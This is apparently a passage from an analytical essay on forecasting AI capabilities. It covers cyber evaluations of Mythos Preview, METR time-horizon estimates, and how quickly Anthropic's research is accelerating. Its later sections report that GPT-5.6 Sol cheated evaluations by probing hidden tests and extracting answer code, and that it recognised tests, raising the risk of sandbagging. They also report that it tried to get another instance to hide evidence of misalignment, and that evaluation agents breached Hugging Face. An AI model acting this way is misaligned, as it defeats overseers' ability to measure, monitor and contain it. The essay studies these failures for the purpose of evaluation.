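Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with "less confidence than for any prior model", a loss of confidence it described as moderate. The conclusion was probably right, because the model's mistakes were basic and a doubling is a high bar. But neither the tasks nor the trend could rule the ability out any longer, so the conclusion rested mostly on private evidence and judgment. People outside the company should therefore have lost more than a moderate amount of confidence.

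### Cyberattack ability

The general index does not show how large the jump was in each threat area. It was much larger in cybersecurity than in biology, where it was small on several tests. Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94% on two long virology tasks, compared with 79% and 91% for Opus 4.6, and it did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of evading DNA order screening.

Anthropic's clearest result came from a test in which models tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox web browser that had already been fixed. Mythos Preview gained full control of the test program in 72% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in less than 1%. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, but it remained far ahead when Anthropic removed them. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the 72% success rate does not apply to attacks on ordinary users.

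The other benchmarks were less informative. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, but Opus 4.6 had already solved 96%. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Anthropic later raised the Opus 4.6 score to 74%, which cut the gap from 16 points to 9.

In AISI's own tests, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulation had no active defenders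 and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed that attack every time, so the new result showed that those failures were not a lasting limit of Mythos Preview.

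Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated exploiting a known flaw from finding an unknown one. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a cyber version of its index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had called the two models equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

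The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Twenty-one notable organizations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had.

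Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantages in this work are probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Determining how much of the difference comes from the model rather than from spending would require running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same code with equal budgets. This uncertainty mattered less for the decision to restrict the model. An attacker needs to both find and exploit flaws. If earlier models were already good at finding them, exploitation was the bottleneck, so a large gain there could matter more than an equal gain in both skills.

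### What earlier models would have predicted

The AECI trend alone implied that a model arriving two months after Opus 4.6 would score a little over 2 points higher, but Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher.

AISI tracked its own trend in cybersecurity, using the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time within a fixed token budget. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length, the 80% horizon, doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that model lay on the trend, the slower rate would predict a horizon of about 28 minutes by April 2026, and the faster rate about 40. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks of eight hours or more, so its horizon was too long for AISI to measure reliably.

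Forecasts for the company network depend heavily on the choice of base rate. Earlier models had made 40 attempts with the full token budget and had never finished the attack, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt about a 2% chance of success. A forecaster who looked at the number of steps completed would have given a higher figure, because Opus 4.6 already got halfway on average, but would still have been surprised by three complete attacks in ten attempts.

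The forecaster did have one warning, because AISI had nearly halved its estimated doubling time within three months. When a growth rate is changing that quickly, its latest value should have a wide margin of error. AISI's February estimate was stable in a narrower sense, because leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check tests how much the estimate depends on individual past models, and could not show whether the next model would follow the same trend.

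### Claude Opus 4.7 and the old line

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 1.0 point above the old trend line on the AECI, which is within the usual scatter, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports a score of 157 on the public index, one point more than Opus 4.6.

This result helps distinguish between explanations of the jump. If all of Anthropic's models had been improving since Opus 4.5 at 28.8 points a year, the rate behind the lowest slope ratio, Opus 4.7 would have been about 5 points above the old line. If the jump was a one-time gain from a larger model, Opus 4.7 would have scored about what it did. thezvi interprets the result this way, attributing Mythos Preview's lead to its size.

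Opus 4.7 is much weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research. Anthropic staff had been using Mythos Preview widely for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, probably too short a time to affect Opus 4.7 much. Opus 4.7's cyber scores are also weak evidence of a return to trend. It gained full control in the Firefox test in only 1.2% of attempts, but Anthropic says it had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities.

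Opus 4.7 also had no effect on Anthropic's slope ratio, because the calculation includes only models that advance the frontier. This rule is a problem after a jump, since a model that scores below the record cannot lower the later slope. At the end of May, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic (2026)) reported that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. A forecaster should also track the trend within each model size.

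Extrapolating from one surprising model is risky, because different interpretations of Mythos Preview lead to different predictions about Anthropic's best model a year later.

| Reading of the jump | Predicted gain over Mythos Preview in a year |
|---|---|
| An outlier, after which models return to the old line | 7.8 points |
| A permanent step up, with the old slope | 13.6 points |
| A faster slope, with the break at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 points |
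| A faster slope, with the break at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 points |

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concluded that the AECI jump was probably an outlier, but it also worked through a fast scenario that it stressed was unlikely. The scenario converted the jump into a 50% time horizon of 87 hours and assumed a doubling every month, which gave more than 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or over five years of full-time work. When METR measured an early version of the model, the 95% interval ended at 55 hours, below the scenario's starting point. The 80% horizon had risen from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours 6 minutes, about half as many doublings as the conversion assumed.

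Stronger evidence of a lasting acceleration came only in the autumn. In April, the reasonable update was to keep the central forecast for the next Opus model near the old line but raise the probability of another jump. Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate of the increase. With eight models on the line and no breaks, the chance that the next model breaks upward is 10%. Counting Mythos Preview as a break and Opus 4.7 as an ordinary model raises it to 17%. That is probably still too low for a model larger than any before it, because the only comparable case in the record, Mythos Preview, broke upward.

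## GPT-5.6 Sol: a test with no usable answer

METR's tasks were too easy to show how far Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon extended beyond 16 hours. When METR ran the same suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that its time horizon estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on ReAct, a simple scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

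| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success instead of failure changed the horizon by a factor of only 1.4. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once it has an estimate it is confident in, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement.

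### Three ways to score a cheating run

Each way of handling these runs is defensible. Counting a run as a failure makes sense when the model copied the answer, because the run doesn't show that the model could have written the program itself. METR also scored earlier models this way, so the results are comparable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut, so the 11.3-hour estimate could be too low.

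Leaving out the runs where the model cheated treats them as missing data, because they don't show what it would have done honestly. This is fair if cheating is unrelated to whether the model would otherwise have succeeded. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, successes make up too large a share of the remaining runs and the estimate is too high.

For some threats, counting the runs as successes is the most relevant choice, though it seems the least natural. The model got a passing score, and an attacker doesn't care whether it followed the rules. Finding a flaw in a test environment is also direct evidence of cybersecurity ability. It is poor evidence of ability in AI research, where there is usually no hidden answer to copy. METR's standard treatment therefore seems the best of the three for assessing research automation, provided readers remember which way it is likely to err.

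METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can influence the model's cheating rate. An evaluator could close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the tasks again, but the new model would then have been tested differently from its predecessors.

### Why the estimates spread so far

An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at four-hour tasks, with 16 honest successes, 2 honest failures and 2 cases of cheating. It also makes 20 attempts at sixteen-hour tasks, with 6 honest successes, 4 honest failures and 10 cases of cheating. The table gives the horizon from a logistic curve through the two success rates. The last column shows what the horizon would be if 2 of the 4 honest failures on the sixteen-hour tasks had been successes.

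| Cheating runs | Four-hour tasks | Sixteen-hour tasks | Horizon | With two more successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80% | 30% | 9.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Left out | 89% | 60% | 22 hours | 256 hours |
| Successes | 90% | 80% | 171 hours | No limit |

When cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls below 50% between 4 and 16 hours. The horizon therefore lies within the range of task lengths tested, and two extra successes barely change it. Under the other two treatments, the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, so the horizon comes from extending the curve to longer tasks that nobody ran. A flatter curve has to be extended further to reach 50%. With two more successes in the bottom row, the success rate is 90% at both lengths, so the curve is flat and never reaches 50%.

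Leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. As with Claude Opus 4.6, results on short tasks could not make up for the missing data. Many of the task lengths were also only estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured human time for 29% of the tasks in the suite.

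### Falling back on the trend

METR used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art". It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy, a level above High.

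The trend makes a horizon of 270 hours look very unlikely, but it hardly helps to choose between 11 hours and 71. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early February. Four and a half months of growth from there gives about 19 hours if horizons double every 7 months, and about 35 hours if they double every 89 days. Measured in doublings, 11 and 71 hours are roughly equally far from the middle of that range, one below it and one above.

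METR's trend in time horizons, if used as evidence, can share the errors of the new model's result because both come from the same kind of test. For example, if models cheat more as they become more capable, counting cheating as failure lowers the newest results most and makes the trend look flatter than the real growth in ability. The next model would then seem to be on trend partly because of the scoring rule.

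A trend from earlier models also can't show whether a new model departs from it. If an evaluator thought there was a 10% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol was far above the trend, an uninformative test leaves that estimate at 10%. "Probably not far beyond the state of the art" then only restates the evaluator's estimate from before the test.

The other benchmark scores could add evidence because they came from different tests. If such scores would look ordinary for 80% of models on the trend but only 40% of models far above it, seeing ordinary scores lowers the 10% probability that the model is far above the trend to about 5%. Undetected cheating would tend to raise scores, so it is unlikely to explain ordinary ones. Saturation is a more worrying explanation. METR did not name the benchmarks, so readers cannot judge how much room the benchmarks left for higher scores.

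METR's conclusion about full automation is better supported than its comparison with the state of the art. Full automation is a much higher bar, and a model could be well ahead of its rivals without reaching it. But METR could no longer repeat its November 2025 argument, which relied on an upper bound of 20 hours, because two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far above 20 hours, and so was the upper end of the interval for the third.

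### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR's next evaluations relied on other kinds of evidence. In September it compared Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, with the company's Fable 5.1. METR (2026) concluded that the new model was a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked automatically. It based this primarily on a single task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information Anthropic provided in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The task shares its name with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. This kind of comparison doesn't require an estimate of the model's horizon in hours. But one task is a narrow basis for judging research ability, and much of the other evidence came from Anthropic itself.

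METR made the larger fix on November 20, when Kinniment and colleagues published its update. They added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and found that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, close to METR's earlier estimates for the period since 2024. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

Longer tasks address only one of the two faults in the GPT-5.6 Sol result. In the invented example, a set of 64-hour tasks would probably show where the success rate falls below 50%, so the evaluator would not have to extend the curve. But the model could still cheat by exploiting an automatic grader, and a longer task would give it more time to find a way.

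The update also included more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

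A plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. It has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

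How reassuring this is depends on whether judgment only lags behind coding or is also improving more slowly. Suppose that models' horizons on judgment tasks are a tenth as long as on coding tasks. If both double every 3.6 months, judgment is only a year behind. If judgment horizons take twice as long to double, the gap will be about thirtyfold after another year. The data don't yet show which is happening. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

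Human grading removes the hidden automatic tests that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, although a model might still learn to write what graders like. It also gives evaluators fewer results, on a coarser scale. Earlier models therefore provide the weakest base rate for the tasks that are hardest to cheat on. The results still lend some support to METR's conclusion in June, because models released later were still only borderline at a job that full automation of AI research would require.

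### When a model recognizes the test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR could see this partly because OpenAI had given it access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. METR had only suspected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could tell it was being tested.

A model that recognizes a test may sandbag, so a low score is less reassuring. In the first example of a failed test, 30% of capable models failed, and a failure lowered the probability that the model was capable from 10% to about 3%. Suppose instead that capable models recognize the test half the time and always fail on purpose when they do. Their failure rate rises to 65%, and the same result lowers the probability only to about 7%. With the 5% cut-off used earlier, the developer would release the model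 in the first case and restrict it in the second.

Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score, if the model works out how the grader operates and tries to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol was this kind of problem. When a model shows signs of recognizing a test, evaluators therefore have reason to widen their estimated range of its abilities in both directions, unless they know how the model uses that knowledge. Reading the model's reasoning is one way to find out, but only as long as the reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing.

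This is why METR was somewhat reassured by the misbehaviour it saw. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, and about a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. METR argued that if OpenAI could detect and report these fairly overt problems, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking. It credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions.

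METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. If visible misbehaviour is evidence that the monitoring works, its absence must be at least slight evidence that the monitoring doesn't. A better-behaved model would produce the same clean record as one that had learned to evade the monitors. METR says evaluators cannot tell the two apart with a traditional evaluation before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

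In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cyber evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the evaluation. Hugging Face's investigators determined that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible, but did not know at first which model it used. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and there is no sign that an earlier assessment had led anyone to expect it. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's security tools had flagged suspicious activity by the agents on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents also gained access to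 other outside systems, including those of a Modal Labs customer. METR had noted GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to get around restrictions in its evaluation, but its conclusions about danger concerned the automation of AI research. Its estimate of how long a software task the model can complete would not have predicted an attack on another company.

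## Anthropic's research threshold: when the trend itself is assessed

In the cases so far, evaluators used the trend from earlier models as evidence about a new one, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires them to assess the trend itself. Under the July 2026 policy, the threshold is met when the pace of research reaches, or is expected to reach, double the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to it, and AI is a plausible cause. Testing a single model can't show whether the threshold has been met, so evaluators have to measure the current pace, choose an earlier pace to compare it with and work out what caused the difference.

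### The earlier pace as a yardstick

Suppose a developer's best score on a capability index rises by 18 points in one year and 10 in the next. In the third year, when AI is doing much of the research, it rises by 28.

| Baseline | Earlier pace | Speed-up in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| Both earlier years | 14 points a year | 2.0 |
| The faster year | 18 points a year | 1.6 |
| The year just before | 10 points a year | 2.8 |

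If the faster year is the baseline, the developer is well short of a doubling. Anthropic's wording supports that baseline only if one year is long enough to count as "sustained". If "sustained" requires two years, the same developer has reached the threshold.

METR's baseline for Anthropic was March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace at some earlier time, METR's ratio would be higher than the one specified in the policy. Others described the baseline differently. Cotra writes that METR compared the latest year with the previous twelve months, and AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Under those descriptions, the ratio in the invented example would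 be 2.8 instead of 2.0.

A baseline that moves forward each year has a different fault, which is that it hides acceleration that builds up over several years. If the pace of progress rises by 40% every year, it doubles about every two years, but a comparison with the previous year always gives a ratio of 1.4. Anthropic's policy avoids this by fixing the baseline in a period before AI contributed much, but someone has to decide when that period ended. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, a baseline that includes 2025 already contains some of the acceleration being measured, so the ratio comes out too low.

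### The February report and its survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The main question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

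In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with that conclusion but did not think the report had established it. The lowest answer staff could choose in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as fifteen who thought it was 1%, so the survey could not support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

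Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that the report counted this missing answer as a no.

Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose one in five respondents misread the question, whichever way they answered. Asking everyone again would correct one of the five high answers and about two of the 11 low ones. Asking just those five again can only lower the number of high answers. The survey's wording may have biased answers in the same direction, because the table containing the main question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

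METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, since the developers in its 2025 trial had believed that AI sped them up when it slowed them down. After a later attempt to measure the effect, METR (2026) thought developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026, but problems with who took part made its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

The objection that mattered most for later reports was to the question itself, because AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. People could still choose the direction of the research while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, making progress much faster. METR therefore recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the various inputs to research.

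METR based its agreement that the risk was very low on its evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A model that only the developer's staff can use has no such public record, and those models would speed up research first.

### Signs of acceleration over the summer

In April, Anthropic had estimated that the speed-up from AI was well below twofold. It then published a figure that suggests a larger gain, reporting that its staff contributed eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

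Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated what the figure implied for research. If people spend a share β of their time on coding, AI multiplies their code by M and nothing else speeds up, a standard economic model gives

researcher speed-up = M^β

With M = 8 and half of all time spent on coding, researchers become about 2.8 times as productive. The result is almost the same whether or not coding and other work can replace each other, because the two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold increase. Progress also depends on computing power, so Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55. That gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times.

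The estimate is sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though that figure was very uncertain. Correcting for the extra lines would reduce the researchers' speed-up to around 2 and the overall speed-up to about 1.5. Even so, the estimate was a reason to doubt that Anthropic was still far from a doubling, and it didn't depend on benchmark scores.

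In its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up below two, although its confidential estimate was only just below. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, which makes the public wording more defensible. But according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR was right, because the gap between the estimate and two was much smaller than any plausible measurement error. If the error on METR's figure of 1.97 had a standard deviation of 0.2, there would be a 44% chance that the true figure was above two.

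METR's November review concluded that catastrophic risk was low but that an early warning threshold had plausibly already been crossed. These conclusions are consistent, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high.

### METR's estimate of the pace

METR published that review on November 5 together with a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing around 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data. They saw benchmark scores for the unreleased models but did not use the models themselves.

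Those scores helped to show whether Claude Mythos Preview's jump was a single step or the start of a faster trend, which had been unclear in April. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the newer internal models did not. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Adding those models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. An evaluator can place an unreleased model on the timeline using the date when most employees got access to it.

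The 1.9 comes from the AECI and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4, which included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. In that case, 1.4 is closer to the truth and Anthropic was well below the threshold. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.9 may be the better measure of Anthropic's own progress.

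Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is hardly narrower than the one from the benchmarks alone, so METR seems to have learned little from the confidential evidence about the size of the speed-up. The evidence probably did more to convince METR that the speed-up was real and that AI was causing it.

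Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, the company said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough. Anthropic could therefore act before the measured ratio had clearly reached two, which is sensible when the measurement is so uncertain. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and it is unclear from the filing whether the doubling had already happened.

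### Separating AI from compute and staff

A faster pace counts towards the threshold only if AI is a plausible cause. METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and called the figure a substantially uncertain judgment.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR had data on the computing power Anthropic used to train its models and could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as a rival explanation for the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the faster pace only if its growth had sped up.

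The effect of staff numbers was harder to separate from the effect of AI. METR had data on headcount, but one researcher it interviewed named hiring as probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

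METR also thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause a year later. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. The claim is therefore about AI that helps researchers, with only early signs of AI that replaces them.

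Whether the 80% figure meets the threshold may depend on how the threshold is worded. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. That falls short of the "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" that Anthropic looked for in its April system card, which Kwa quotes. Cotra paraphrases the July policy as requiring that the total pace double and that AI be a plausible cause, which is easier to satisfy.

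Outsiders cannot repeat the separation. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published report gives neither the speed-up nor AI's share for individual stages of training. Readers can see from the benchmark trend that progress accelerated, but they mostly have to rely on METR's explanation of why.

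Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that withholding so much evidence limits outside scrutiny of METR's findings. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that rivals could use the details to speed up their own research. This is a serious reason, because publishing such details would increase the very risk being assessed. But it doesn't rule out giving a second independent reviewer the same access. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. A second reviewer would make both facts matter less.

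### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their work is only one input to progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimated the researchers' speedup in three steps.

1. Capabilities improve through larger training runs and through better software, meaning algorithms and model designs. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra estimates that it must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the total speed-up and AI's share.
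2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of faster progress, Cotra puts the current figure at around 10.

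She compares this to researchers who experience ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring more people could not have the same effect, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The answer depends heavily on how experiment compute changes. The first three columns of the table below follow Cotra's first two steps. The last column gives the labour speed-up needed if the developer increases experiment compute by the same factor as labour.

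| Software's share of earlier progress | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up, no extra compute | Labour speed-up with matching compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Half | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do what the last column assumes. Once AI makes experiments easier to write, a company gains more from having the computing power to run them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute.

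Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Under this split, 44% of the acceleration is due to AI and 36% to research compute.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from incentives instead of measuring it, and this is the weak point. Compute becomes more costly as Anthropic diverts more of it from training or customers, so the company may have added much less than the formula assumes. He acknowledges this and calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

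Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made experiments easy to write, then without AI it would have had neither gain, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. It is better to separate the two in a forecast, because AI's help can grow with each new model, while more compute requires more chips. The public evidence is not enough to determine how much compute Anthropic added, but Tadepalli's argument is a good reason to treat tenfold as closer to the top of the plausible range than the middle.

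Cotra notes that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, they said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a wider survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that people reported working a median of 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If the same ratio held for Anthropic's staff, working 12 times as fast would mean producing about 6 to 8 times as much value.

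In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity. By October the pace had about doubled, but even the 12-fold gain reported in the polls was well below that estimate. If AI caused most of the doubling, Anthropic's estimate of the necessary gain was several times too high.

### Forecasts made at the old pace

An acceleration makes forecasts based on the old pace too low, including those in assessments unrelated to AI research. Suppose that horizons used to double every 7 months and now double every 3.5. Over a year, they would grow by a factor of 11 rather than 3.3. A developer that expected to need a safeguard in twelve months would need it in six.

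Refitting the trend corrects the problem only slowly. If progress ran at the old pace for two years and at double that pace for one, a straight line fitted to all three years has a slope only 26% above the old one. Forecasters who knew the field well also missed the change. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

An outdated trend can also make an evaluator discount a correct test. In Example 2, the trend had four times the weight of the test. With those weights, if the trend predicts a 4-hour horizon and the test correctly measures 16 hours, the combined estimate is only about 5 hours. The evaluator should widen the trend's margin of error as soon as there are signs of acceleration, which gives the test more weight even before anyone knows the new pace.

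METR's estimate is for one developer and for tasks with clear answers, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included the other developers, so forecasters should not double every old growth rate. For another company's model, or for help with laboratory work, they should treat the old pace as one possibility and twice that pace as another. If the doubling time at the old pace is 7 months, horizons would grow over six months by a factor of 1.8 at the old pace and 3.3 at twice that pace. If growth by a factor of 3.3 would take the model past a danger threshold, the developer should prepare for it even if it considers 1.8 more likely.

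A forecast based on the current pace may be too low. Cotra warns that faster research could produce models that speed up research further. The next year would bring two years of progress at the old pace if the current pace held, and 2.9 years' worth if the pace doubled again over that year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the supply of chips could become one if Tadepalli is right about research compute.

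## Rules on reusing results from earlier models

Full testing of a new model takes weeks, and developers sometimes release several models within a few months. Regulators and companies therefore have rules for when an earlier model's results can replace new tests.

### The EU's similarity rule

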